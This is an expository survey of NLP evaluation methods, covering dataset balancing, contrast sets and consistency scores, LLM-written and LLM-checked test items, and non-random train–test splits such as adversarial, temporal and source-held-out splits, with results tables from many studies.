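Each of the four words appears once with each label in training, so the dataset meets the standard of a competency problem. A model could still memorise the four pairs. Such a model would label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good", and it would have no basis for labelling "good". To prevent this, the collectors would have to balance pairs of words as well. SNLI's 28,000 words make about 392 million pairs. Even a model that has learned every pair correctly can misclassify sarcasm.

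Second, they argue that balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. They use the function XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| Original input | Label | Added input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

In the original half, neither input predicts the label alone, but the two together determine it. The added half balances the pairs, so each appears once with each label and a model can no longer learn XOR from them. It could still learn that the star reverses the answer, but that rule combines three features, and balancing those combinations too would leave nothing that predicts the label. In general, if the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing all combinations of up to n words makes the labels unpredictable. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether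 some intermediate amount of balancing would remove every shortcut but keep something to learn.

They also argue that we wouldn't want a perfectly balanced dataset. People leave most of what they mean unsaid, and readers fill it in with defaults. Someone who receives a gift is probably happy, and a banana is probably yellow. A model trained on data that pairs every default with its opposite would have no basis for guessing when the text doesn't give the answer. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where they want models to have no default.

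As further evidence, Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which, they suggest, larger models keep finding subtler correlations. The first models tested on HellaSwag, a dataset of common-sense questions built with an earlier filtering method, scored 47%, and later ones reached 93%. On SWAG, a similar dataset, scores rose from 59% to 86%. Their explanation may be right, but scores would also rise if the models had become better at common sense, and we can't tell which happened from the scores alone.

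Schwartz and Stanovsky's logical arguments are sound objections to perfect balance, but few people need perfect balance. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model handles negation can balance the dataset for negation without also balancing it for the colour of bananas. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. They also propose collecting more examples of negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, which would fill gaps that linguists already know about.

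### What partial filling achieves

Language models have made it easier to fill a gap that someone has already identified. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) searched SNLI for two-word phrases that predict a label, such as "is sleeping" and "a cat". A language model then rewrote the premises of 14,631 training pairs so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. Two language models checked each edit, and only edits that both approved were kept.

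ELECTRA-Small, a small language model trained on ordinary SNLI, got both versions right in 63.5% of 468 pairs of original and edited examples. Further training on a mixture of edited and ordinary data raised this to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The test pairs came from the same procedure as the edited training data and targeted the same kind of phrase, so the result shows that the method fills the gaps it targets, but not whether it fills others. *CoBA* (2025) targets several biases at once with its generated text, including gender bias, and reports better results on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

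Methods for selecting training data have also improved. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found that common scores for an example's importance or difficulty depend largely on its spurious features, so they can be a poor guide to which examples to keep. Their method scores spurious and relevant features separately and keeps informative examples both with and without the spurious features. An ordinary model trained on the selected examples did better than leading methods for removing bias, in some cases with only 10% of the original data.

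Uselis and colleagues ran the most direct test of what data to collect. They trained image classifiers on artificial pictures in which they controlled every combination of two properties, such as colour and shape, and tested the classifiers on combinations missing from the training data. The classifiers did better when the training data covered more combinations, but not when it only added more pictures of the same ones.

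They also proved that a model may need to see only a few combinations. Suppose a network represents each colour and each shape as a fixed set of numbers, and represents a red square by adding the set for "red" to the set for "square". If each colour and each shape appears in two training combinations, that is enough for the network to recognise all the rest. With 30 colours and 30 shapes, that is 60 combinations out of 900. Networks trained from scratch developed this structure only when the training data was very diverse, and large pretrained models appeared to have it only in part. The experiments favour the training method because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its test results. They also varied only two labelled properties at a time.

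This weakens the counting argument for training sets, because a model with the right structure doesn't need to see a billion combinations. But someone still has to know which properties to combine, and an evaluator can't assume a model has the right structure without testing it on combinations missing from the dataset.

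## How do contrast sets work, and what did they find?

Because an evaluator can't cover every combination, Gardner and colleagues propose leaving most of the gaps empty and filling a small region around each of many test examples. They illustrate this with points in a plane, where the evaluator picks a test point, draws a small circle around it and labels some new points inside the circle. If the correct boundary crosses the circle, some of the new points belong to the other class, and a model that has learned the simple boundary gets them wrong. The amount of work depends on the number of circles, not on the number of possible combinations.

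They call the test example at the centre the pivot, x. Their definitions use a function d that measures the distance between two inputs, and a radius ε:

- The local decision boundary around x is the set of all inputs x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, together with their correct labels.
- A contrast set C(x) is any sample from that set, usually chosen so that the labels differ from the pivot's.
- A model is consistent on C(x) if it labels every example in it correctly. Its contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets on which it is consistent, and the pivot counts as part of the set.

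"Boundary" has an unusual meaning here. It refers to a labelled region, because text has no continuous space in which to draw a line.

The definitions don't specify d, and no obvious formula fits film reviews. Counting changed letters doesn't work, since inserting "not" changes as many letters as inserting "now". Gardner and colleagues let experts judge which changes count as small and which of those to make, so in practice neither d nor ε has a value.

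The edits have to be small to preserve the original example's incidental features. The SVM trained on unedited reviews, for instance, relied on "romantic" as a sign of a positive review. A model that does this will give the same label to a positive review of a romantic film and to a negative edit that keeps the word, so it will get one of them wrong.

### Writing the edits

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's builders also write its contrast sets, ideally before releasing the dataset. The builders first list the phenomena the dataset is supposed to test. They then draw examples, called pivots, from the ordinary test set, edit each one to change one of the listed phenomena, and label the result. The edits should stay within what the original test set covers, since the aim is to test the same abilities more thoroughly.

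The MATRES dataset tests whether a model can put events in order. One sentence in its contrast sets says that an astronaut's career followed a normal path "once" NASA picked her, and changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events. For DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions tend to follow the order of the paragraph, the editors swapped the order of events, changed "shortest" to "longest" and added reasoning steps. For NLVR2, in which a model must decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs, they edited the sentence or replaced one of the photographs.

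The editors do not look at any model's answers while they work, because that would steer the edits towards one model's weaknesses. The only exception Gardner and colleagues allow is testing a few early edits on a model to see which phenomena deserve the most time.

A contrast set is almost the opposite of a collection of adversarial examples. To make an adversarial example, someone alters an input until a model changes its answer, even though the correct answer stays the same. A contrast set instead reveals when a model keeps its answer after a change to the input that makes a different answer correct.

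### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten existing datasets and tested a leading 2020 model for each dataset. Most of the models were built on BERT, RoBERTa or a similar language model, and each was trained on its dataset's original training set.

| Dataset and task | Edits | Sets | Original score | Score on edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM: is an argument for or against a claim? | 217 | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
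| IMDb: is a review positive? | 488 | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES: which event came first? | 401 | 239 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a text | 339 | 70 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Quoref: whom or what does a word refer to? | 700 | 415 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES: applying a described cause to a new case | 974 | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 994 | 479 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
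| English parsing: which word does a phrase modify? | 150 | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 646 | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| DROP: numerical reasoning about a text | 947 | 623 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

Scores fell on all ten datasets, by between 4.6 points (PERSPECTRUM) and 25.7 points (DROP). The declines are hard to compare because the datasets use different measures. Some use accuracy, DROP and Quoref use F1, and ROPES and MC-TACO count only exact matches.

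For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 examples. Reviews took more time because they are long. Three people spent about 70 hours writing and checking 588 of them, or about seven minutes each. Parsing edits took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allowed the change and the editor had to redo part of the grammatical analysis by hand.

Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets to check whether the edited examples were simply harder or badly labelled. They used at least 100 examples before and after editing, and nobody took a test they had written.

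| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | People's fall | Model's fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |

For IMDb, extra difficulty explains almost none of the fall in the model's score. For Quoref it could explain nearly half, although with so few examples a difference of 6.8 points may also be partly due to chance. The comparison leaves out DROP, MC-TACO and parsing, where the models' scores fell furthest, so we can't tell how much harder those edits were for people.

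### How to read a consistency score

Consistency is almost always lower than accuracy, because one error makes a model inconsistent on the whole set. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be consistent on 81% of sets with two examples and 53% of sets with six. Comparing consistency across datasets is therefore misleading unless the sets are the same size. BoolQ's sets contain nearly six examples on average, including the pivot. If every set were that size and errors were independent, the BoolQ model would have been consistent on about 17% of them. Its actual consistency was 59.0%, which suggests that it did well on some paragraphs and badly on others.

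When each set has exactly one edit, the accuracy on the pivots (a) and the accuracy on the edits (b) limit the consistency (c). A model can't get both right more often than it gets either one right, so c is at most the smaller of a and b. Each error makes at most one pair inconsistent with the correct answers, so c is at least a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative. If errors on pivots and edits are independent, c = ab.

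| Dataset | Lowest possible | If independent | Observed | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 78.0 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 84.2 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 76.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 85.7 |
| English parsing | 10.7 | 29.8 | 17.3 | 46.0 |

For IMDb, the observed 77.8% is close to the 79.0% that independent errors would give, but this is little evidence of independence, because both accuracies are so high that the lowest possible value is only one point below 79.0%. The observed figure is slightly below even that minimum, by more than rounding can explain, so the three published figures probably don't describe exactly the same reviews.

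The parsing result is much more informative. Take the sentence "They demanded talks with local US commanders". The commanders are the people to talk to, so the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks". If the editor changes the ending to "with great urgency", the phrase belongs to "demanded". The published percentages correspond to these numbers of pairs:

| | Edit right | Edit wrong |
|---|---|---|
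| Original right | 26 | 71 |
| Original wrong | 43 | 10 |

The parser got exactly one sentence right in 114 of the 150 pairs (76%), compared with about 51% expected if errors were independent. It got both right in 17.3% of pairs, below the 25% expected from choosing randomly between the two plausible attachments. A fixed preference would explain this. If the parser always attaches "with" to "talks" after "demanded talks", whatever follows, it will get only one version right.

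Such preferences would also fit the sentences people wrote better than the edited ones, which is consistent with the parser's scores of 64.7% on the originals and 46.0% on the edited versions. Gardner and colleagues doubt that an ordinary test set would reveal this problem, because any particular sequence of three words is rare and labelling sentence structure is expensive. The same type of parser scores 95.7% on the standard English test.

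A low consistency score can also hide a simpler problem in the dataset. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, tested systems that detect misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Roman letters. They began with a public dataset that replaced offensive words with placeholders. The placeholders gave away the label, so a rule that flagged every comment containing one was always right.

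They then wrote 163 pairs of their own. In 72 of these, one sentence calls a woman a slur and the other says that calling her that is wrong, so a list of slurs can't separate them. The best of five simple classifiers was right on 93% of these sentences and consistent on 82% of the pairs. In the pooled results, the best model missed 14 of the 72 abusive sentences and flagged none of the others, so its consistency was the same as its accuracy on abusive sentences. Reporting that accuracy would have been more useful to a moderator.

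On the full dataset, consistency did add information. A learned word list and a Naive Bayes classifier, which weighs words and pairs of words, were both right 76.7% of the time, but the word list was consistent on 62.6% of pairs and the Naive Bayes classifier on 52.8%. (Part of the difference may come from 90 unpaired sentences, which count only towards accuracy.)

### Scores of later models

The models in the table of ten datasets date from 2020, and some of their failures have since nearly disappeared. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, trained 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their best result on the edited IMDb reviews was 95.7%, 0.3 points below the same model's ordinary test score. The best result on BoolQ's contrast sets was 79.3%, still 9.9 points below that model's ordinary test score.

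They also measured the consistency of Flan-T5-11B, a language model already trained on these datasets' training data. It was much more consistent than the 2020 models on IMDb, ROPES, Quoref and MC-TACO. On BoolQ and DROP, it had higher ordinary scores without a similar gain in consistency. Asking the model to write out its reasoning did not raise its consistency on any dataset.

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, report newer scores for DROP.

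| Model | Original score (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| MTMSN, the model of 2020 | 79.9 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70.9 | 35.5 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 84.3 | 53.5 |

MTMSN was trained on DROP, while the two newer models were given only a prompt with three worked examples. The newer models may lose points for correct answers in an unexpected form, because F1 compares an answer with the reference word by word. Both are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so 53.5% does not measure what the best current models can do.

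Gill and colleagues tested the same two models on CondaQA, a 2022 dataset that pairs each question with a passage containing a negation and three edited versions of that passage. In one example, the original passage describes a fire that destroyed nearly everything a man owned except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could still play the guitar. The first edit expresses the negation in other words, the second changes what it applies to (now only the car survives), and the third removes it. A model that answers correctly only when the negation is removed can't handle negation, while one that is right only when the negation is present may be relying on an artifact.

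Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 48.5% of these sets and o3-mini on 45.9%, compared with 81.6% for people. People were right on 91.9% of the original passages, about ten points higher than their consistency score.

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) includes the contrast sets for IMDb and BoolQ in a suite of tests based on the EU's AI Act. A model from 2023 did almost as well on the edited IMDb reviews as on ordinary ones, so the IMDb set now does little to distinguish between good models.

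### What a good score leaves open

Gardner and colleagues state that contrast sets can show that a model fails but not that it is competent. An editor writes only a few of the many possible inputs near a pivot, so the model may still fail on the rest. Consistency on the chosen edits is therefore an upper limit on how well the model does in the whole region.

The edits determine how loose the limit is. In the earlier example of negated reviews, a rule that uses only the key word scores 96% on a random split, and a second model scores 95% on both plain and negated reviews. Suppose an editor makes one change to each test review, and the second model's errors are independent.

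| Edit | Consistency of the key-word rule | Consistency of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the key word with its opposite ("good" to "bad") | 96% | 90% |
| Add or remove "not" | 0% | 90% |

Both edits are small and always reverse the label. With the first, the wrong model still scores higher, because the key-word rule labels the edited review correctly whenever the review is plain. The second exposes the rule completely, but an editor would choose it only after thinking of negation. Building a contrast set therefore still requires guessing where the gaps are, but the people guessing know the task well and don't need to know how any model works.

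The size of the fall also depends on the mix of edits. Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 of their DROP edits into three types. The model's F1 fell from an original score of 79.9 to 67.5 on edits that added a reasoning step, 53.2 on those that reversed the meaning of part of the question, and 47.3 on those that changed the order of events. Using only added steps would therefore have produced a fall of about 12 points, and using only reordered events a fall of about 33. Neither figure estimates the error on a target distribution, because the editors did not choose edits in proportion to how often such cases occur.

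For some datasets, it isn't clear which phenomena the experts should list. BoolQ's questions come from people's Google searches, and Gardner and colleagues concede that they have no definite set of intended phenomena. Their method works best for a dataset designed to test an ability. If the aim is to predict how a model will do on next month's searches, a random sample of searches is the better test.

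Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) point out in *ER-TEST* that evaluators have to leave out examples that nobody can edit suitably, and that a given type of edit won't fit every example. The pivots, which are the original examples that editors change, can therefore differ from the rest of the test set. The parser chose the right attachment for 79% of all prepositions in the original data but only 65% of those in the pivots, which the editors had picked for their ambiguity.

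Finally, edits can introduce new artifacts, as the edited IMDb reviews did. A model trained on such edits could score well by learning the editors' habits. Gardner and colleagues therefore do not supply similar contrast sets for training. Other researchers do train on edited examples, but testing on edits from the same source is then much less useful.

### Letting language models write the edits

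Automatic methods can easily rephrase a sentence or swap words, but Gardner and colleagues doubted that these methods could reliably make edits that change the correct label, since this usually requires a model that can already do the task.

Evidence from adversarial attacks supports the doubt. Gupta and colleagues examined five programs that alter words or letters to fool a model while supposedly preserving the correct label. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, GPT-4 judged that about 40% of the alterations by three of the programs changed the correct label, moving examples across the correct boundary without the programs detecting it. Gupta and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was wrong 10 to 20% of the time.

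Some automatic "contrast sets" avoid the problem by keeping the label unchanged. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, had language models rewrite film reviews, news articles and SNLI's sentence pairs so that each kept its label. This can be a useful test of stability, but a model that ignores the edit passes it, so it is not the test that Gardner and colleagues proposed. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) builds contrast sets for multiple-choice questions by graph mining, without a language model, to limit the biases that a model might add.

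Gill and colleagues tested whether GPT-4-Turbo could do the experts' job by having it write new questions and edits for the passages in CondaQA and DROP. The instructions written for human workers gave poor results, so the researchers broke the task into steps. To change what a negation applies to, for example, the model identified what the sentence negated, wrote a question with that as its answer, and then edited the sentence so that the answer changed. In the final versions, 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions followed the guidelines. Most types of edit were usually valid, but those that added a reasoning step often were not.

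Sixteen language researchers then compared generated questions and edits with human-written ones, without knowing which was which. They often preferred the generated ones, probably because these were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely. The generated sets were also easier for most models, even after Gill and colleagues removed invalid and ambiguous items. The table gives the percentage of sets on which each model was consistent.

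| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 28.0 | 56.0 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 60.0 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| o3-mini | 60.0 | 76.0 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.0 | 30.0 | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.0 | 44.0 | 39.5 | 38.6 |

On CondaQA, Llama-3.3-70B ranked first on the human-written contrast sets and last on the generated ones. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated sets can't be trusted even for ranking models. They may be right, but the CondaQA percentages correspond to only 43 or 44 sets of each kind, so some of the change in ranking could be due to chance. The model that wrote the generated sets also dates from 2024, and newer models may write harder edits.

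A model that helps write a test can also have an unfair advantage on it. Yadav and Bhardwaj report that a leading language model labelled all 416 of their Hinglish sentences correctly, but it had helped write them. They call the result an "optimistic ceiling".

### Letting language models check the labels

A language model could do the more modest job of checking existing pairs. Tang and Qu (2026) tested this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. They used minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ in one respect and only one is supposed to be acceptable. A language model being tested passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. They used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12 native speakers. Three language models from different companies then checked the same pairs.

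When the checkers had to choose the better sentence in each English pair, they agreed with the human majority 94 to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But in 19 pairs, at most half the judges had chosen the sentence the benchmark labelled acceptable. The checkers found only 9 to 20% of these pairs, while a single human judge found 47%. Most of the benchmark's labels are right, so a checker that almost always accepts the label will agree with people very often and still miss most of the wrong labels.

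The checkers also rejected good pairs, and other language models were less accurate on these pairs. Tang and Qu scored ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on pairs whose labels most people supported. The main checker, chosen in advance, was Gemini 3.8 Flash rating each sentence separately. The models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs it had flagged than on the others. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random made no difference.

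Ordinary difficulty explains part of this, since the models also did 13.7 points worse on good pairs that a single human judge had flagged. But the gap was larger for every checker. In one French example, 92% of the native speakers preferred a sentence with the word "copinages" to one with the English borrowing "plugs". Six of the seven checking methods rejected the label favouring "copinages", and only two of the ten models preferred that sentence. Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models share these preferences because they were trained on similar text, though they did not test this directly.

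Deleting the flagged pairs therefore creates a systematic gap in the test set where language models tend to fail and people do not. Tang and Qu fixed their methods in advance and repeated the experiment in Dutch. Flagged pairs there were 13.4 points harder, and deleting them raised scores by 1.6 points more than random deletion did. In the English and French data, the order of the ten models barely changed, so deletion mainly distorted the absolute scores. They did not test larger models, which may have different weaknesses. They advise sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them, because many will be both valid and hard.

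## What do non-random splits of the same data show?

Writing a contrast set takes many hours of expert work. Dividing the existing examples differently takes much less, because nobody has to write or label anything. Maas and colleagues did a simple version of this by using different films for training and testing.

In a non-random split, the test examples deliberately differ from the training examples in some respect. Researchers have chosen them in many ways.

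| Split by | What goes into the test set |
|---|---|
| Length | the longest texts |
| Time | the most recent examples |
| Source or group | every example from certain hospitals, websites or people |
| Cluster | whole groups of similar examples |
| Likelihood | texts with a low probability under a language model |
| Distance | examples far from the training examples |
| Bias | examples that contradict a common correlation |

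To split by cluster or distance, researchers first convert each example into a list of numbers, usually with a neural network, so that similar examples have similar numbers. A different network can therefore produce a different split.

*Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (Godbole and Jia, 2022) puts the texts to which a language model assigns the lowest probability in the test set. Compared with random splits, these likelihood splits raised the error rates of leading models by 93% on SNLI, by 59% on SPIDER, where the task is to turn questions into database queries, and by 33% on BoolQ. These increases are relative, so a 93% rise would take an error rate from 10% to 19.3%. Godbole and Jia found that their splits did not unfairly penalise the language model used to create them, unlike AFLite's filtering, which was unfair to the model it used, RoBERTa.

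### Choosing a distant test set

The Wasserstein distance is one measure of how far apart two sets of examples are. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance moved. Suppose four reviews are 10, 12, 40 and 42 words long, and we put two in the training set and two in the test set. If the test set has the reviews of 10 and 40 words, each length has to move by 2 words to match the training set, so the distance is 2. If it has the reviews of 40 and 42 words, each length has to move by 30 words, so the distance is 30.

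The hardest split on this measure is the one with the largest distance, but finding it is impractical. There are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 test examples from 1,000. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, use an approximation:

1. Store the examples in a ball tree, an index that makes it quick to look up the nearest neighbours of any example.
2. Pick one example at random as the centre of the test set.
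3. Move its nearest neighbours from the training set to the test set, one at a time, until the test set is large enough.
4. Train a model on the remaining examples and test it.
5. Repeat with other random centres and average the results.

This gives a compact test region with no training examples inside it. The split may be far from the worst possible one, because the centre is random. If the centre lies in the middle of the data, training examples will still surround the test region.

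### Seven language tasks

Søgaard and colleagues call these adversarial splits. They compared them with random splits and with length splits, in which every test sentence was longer than any training sentence. They also tested each model on a new sample from a similar source to find out which kind of split best predicted performance on new text.

Most of their scores are error reductions, which compare a model's performance p_s with that of a simple baseline, p_b:

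r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is equal to the baseline, and below 0 is worse than the baseline. The baseline is random guessing, except for headlines, where it is a copy of the input sentence.

| Task | Random | Length | Adversarial | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Detecting which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
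| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Rating translations (error, so lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

The random split gave scores that were too high on all seven tasks. The difference was largest when a simple classifier had to tell from BERT's representation of a sentence whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. If guessing is right half the time, a score of 0.808 means an accuracy of 90%, and 0.450 means 73%.

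The harder splits predicted the new results better, but not reliably. On average, the score on the new sample differed by 0.13 from the random split's estimate, by 0.10 from the length split's and by 0.08 from the adversarial split's. The translation task is scored with an error measure and the other tasks with error reductions, but leaving translation out of the averages gives the same order. The adversarial split came closest on four tasks, the length split on two and the random split on one. The adversarial split still overestimated performance on four tasks and underestimated it on the other three.

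Testing on long sentences wasn't always harder. The models did better on the longest tweets and news headlines than on random ones, perhaps because longer texts contain more clues. The result also depends on which lengths are held out. When Søgaard and colleagues held out sentences of randomly chosen lengths instead of the longest ones, the swapped-word score was 0.798, about the same as on a random split.

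The random split also ranked two versions of the part-of-speech tagger in the wrong order. One version had a final layer that chooses all the tags in a sentence together, so each tag can depend on its neighbours.

| Tagger | Random split | New sample |
|---|---|---|
| With the final layer | 0.962 | 0.927 |
| Without it | 0.952 | 0.930 |

A developer who relied on the random split would have kept the layer, although the tagger did slightly better without it on new text. Søgaard and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but it comes from one comparison on one new sample.

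### Were the new samples from the same domain?

These results count against random splits only if the new samples are texts that the models should handle. Søgaard and colleagues define a domain as a collection of similar text sources and consider all their new samples in-domain. For tagging, the original text came from the *Wall Street Journal* and the new text from Xinhua, a Chinese news agency. They trained a simple classifier on common words to check how different the two were. It could tell the newspaper's development section (the part used for tuning) from the Xinhua text 69% of the time, and from the newspaper's own standard test section 64% of the time.

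By that measure, the new text was only slightly more distinctive than the original test section. But word counts don't capture grammar or differences in how people assigned the tags. Søgaard and colleagues concede that such annotator differences could explain the tagging result. They report this word-count check only for tagging.

It is less clear that the training and new sentences share a domain for the two tasks with the largest falls. The training sentences came from the Toronto Book Corpus and the new ones from Project Gutenberg, which mostly has older, out-of-copyright books. A classifier that looks for swapped words could easily mistake old-fashioned word order for a swap. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the model is meant to handle English prose of any period or only modern fiction.

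For emojis, headlines and news, the new samples were later texts from the same source. On these tasks, the random split overestimated performance by only 0.03 to 0.06. Its estimates differed from the results on new samples by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.06 for the adversarial split and 0.07 for the length split. Three tasks are too few to settle which split is best, and the emoji task accounts for much of the difference between the splits. But the harder splits' advantage in the full comparison clearly depends on the tasks where the source changed.

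A gap in time alone can also lower a model's score. Søgaard and colleagues trained three headline models on similar amounts of text, tested them all on articles from 2004, and measured how many word pairs the generated headlines shared with the real ones. The model trained on articles from 1999 to 2003 beat the copying baseline by 0.098, and the one trained on a random half of the articles from 1994 to 2003 beat it by 0.095. The model trained on articles from 1994 to 1998 beat it by only 0.051. Part of this difference had a trivial cause, which was that "US" had largely replaced "U.S." in the newer headlines.

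### When a different test set is no harder

In *Splytters*, Larson and Shah (2026) collected 31 splitting methods in a software library and compared several on the same datasets. They used a fixed neural network to convert each text into numbers, then trained a linear classifier on those numbers. The table shows the classifier's balanced accuracy on a random split and how many points it lost on four harder splits.

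| Split | TREC (questions) | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News | CLINC-150 (user requests) | DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random: accuracy | 87.2 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| Examples far from the average: loss | 35.5 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| Least similarity between the sets: loss | 36.1 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| Whole clusters: loss | 13.4 | 6.8 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
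| Labels unusual for their cluster: loss | 34.1 | 10.5 | 33.2 | 18.8 | 15.9 |

The second of these harder splits treats the examples as a network of similarities and cuts it where the links are weakest. It caused the largest loss, 36.1 points on TREC, but no loss on SST-2, even though a classifier could tell the two sides of the SST-2 split apart with an AUC of 0.995, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The training sentences averaged 7.2 words and the test sentences 15.3, but the sentiment classifier was about equally accurate on short and long sentences.

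This result follows from the formula for the overstatement, because the groups' shares changed almost as much as possible but their error rates were almost the same. How different two sets look is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's score will fall.

The effect of a split also varies between datasets. In *Your train-test split may be doing you a disservice*, ljvmiranda921 tried Søgaard and colleagues' adversarial split on three datasets for finding names in text. Compared with the standard splits, F1 fell from 0.46 to 0.31 on the first dataset, from 0.87 to 0.81 on the second and from 0.86 to 0.85 on the third. Putting the longest texts in the test set instead raised F1 on the first dataset from 0.46 to 0.49.

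Larson and Shah found the largest losses with a linear classifier on top of a fixed network, which is less flexible than a network trained for the task. They therefore also trained two networks on 400,000 scanned documents. LayoutLMv3, which uses each page's text, layout and image, scored 94.9% on a random split and 11.9 to 14.9 points lower on two harder splits. ResNet-50, which uses only the image, scored 90.6% on the random split and 19.9 to 24.3 points lower on the harder ones.

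### Holding out whole hospitals and cameras

Splits by source are easier to justify than splits by length or distance, because they often match a change that will happen in use. For example, a hospital may buy a system trained on patients from other hospitals. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with splits of this kind, and the table gives results for six of them.

| Task | Groups kept apart | Score on familiar groups | Score on new groups |
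|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours in tissue | hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Identifying animals in photographs | cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding wheat heads in photographs | places and times | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Identifying the genetic change in a cell | experimental batches | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Predicting the activity of molecules | core structures | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Completing computer code | code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

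The measures differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row. Some of these drops could occur because the new groups are harder for any model. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the wheat heads harder to detect. To control for this, Koh and colleagues trained a second wheat model on a mixture that included photographs from the test regions, then tested both models on the same kind of photographs. The second model scored 63.3 and the original scored 49.6, so about 14 points of the drop came from unfamiliarity with the regions. They made the same comparison for the cell images.

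The tumour comparison doesn't have this control, since the two scores come from different hospitals. The dataset also has only five hospitals, and retraining the model changed its score on the new hospital by several points.

In another dataset, difficulty explained almost all of the gap between groups. A model predicted whether pedestrians stopped by New York police had an illegal weapon. With the threshold set to find 60% of all weapons, 36% of the white pedestrians it flagged had one, compared with 14% of the Black pedestrians. Training on the same number of stops, all of Black pedestrians, did not help, and the figure for Black pedestrians was then 13%. The researchers think the available information predicts the outcome less well for Black pedestrians, a problem that collecting more of the same records would not fix.

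Koh and colleagues chose their ten datasets because scores fell, so the table doesn't show what usually happens. They also describe shifts that made little difference. A model trained to rate Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 did at most 1.1 points worse on later years than one trained on those later years. On Yelp, the largest such difference was 3.1 points. A model trained to recognise objects in New York street scenes scored 87.9% on new images from New York and 86.9% on images from California.

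### Molecules with a new core

Chemical datasets contain many close variants of the same molecule, and a random split puts such variants in both the training and test sets. Drug developers, however, frequently want predictions for new kinds of molecule. Chemists therefore often use scaffold splits, which put all molecules with the same core structure (the scaffold) in the same set.

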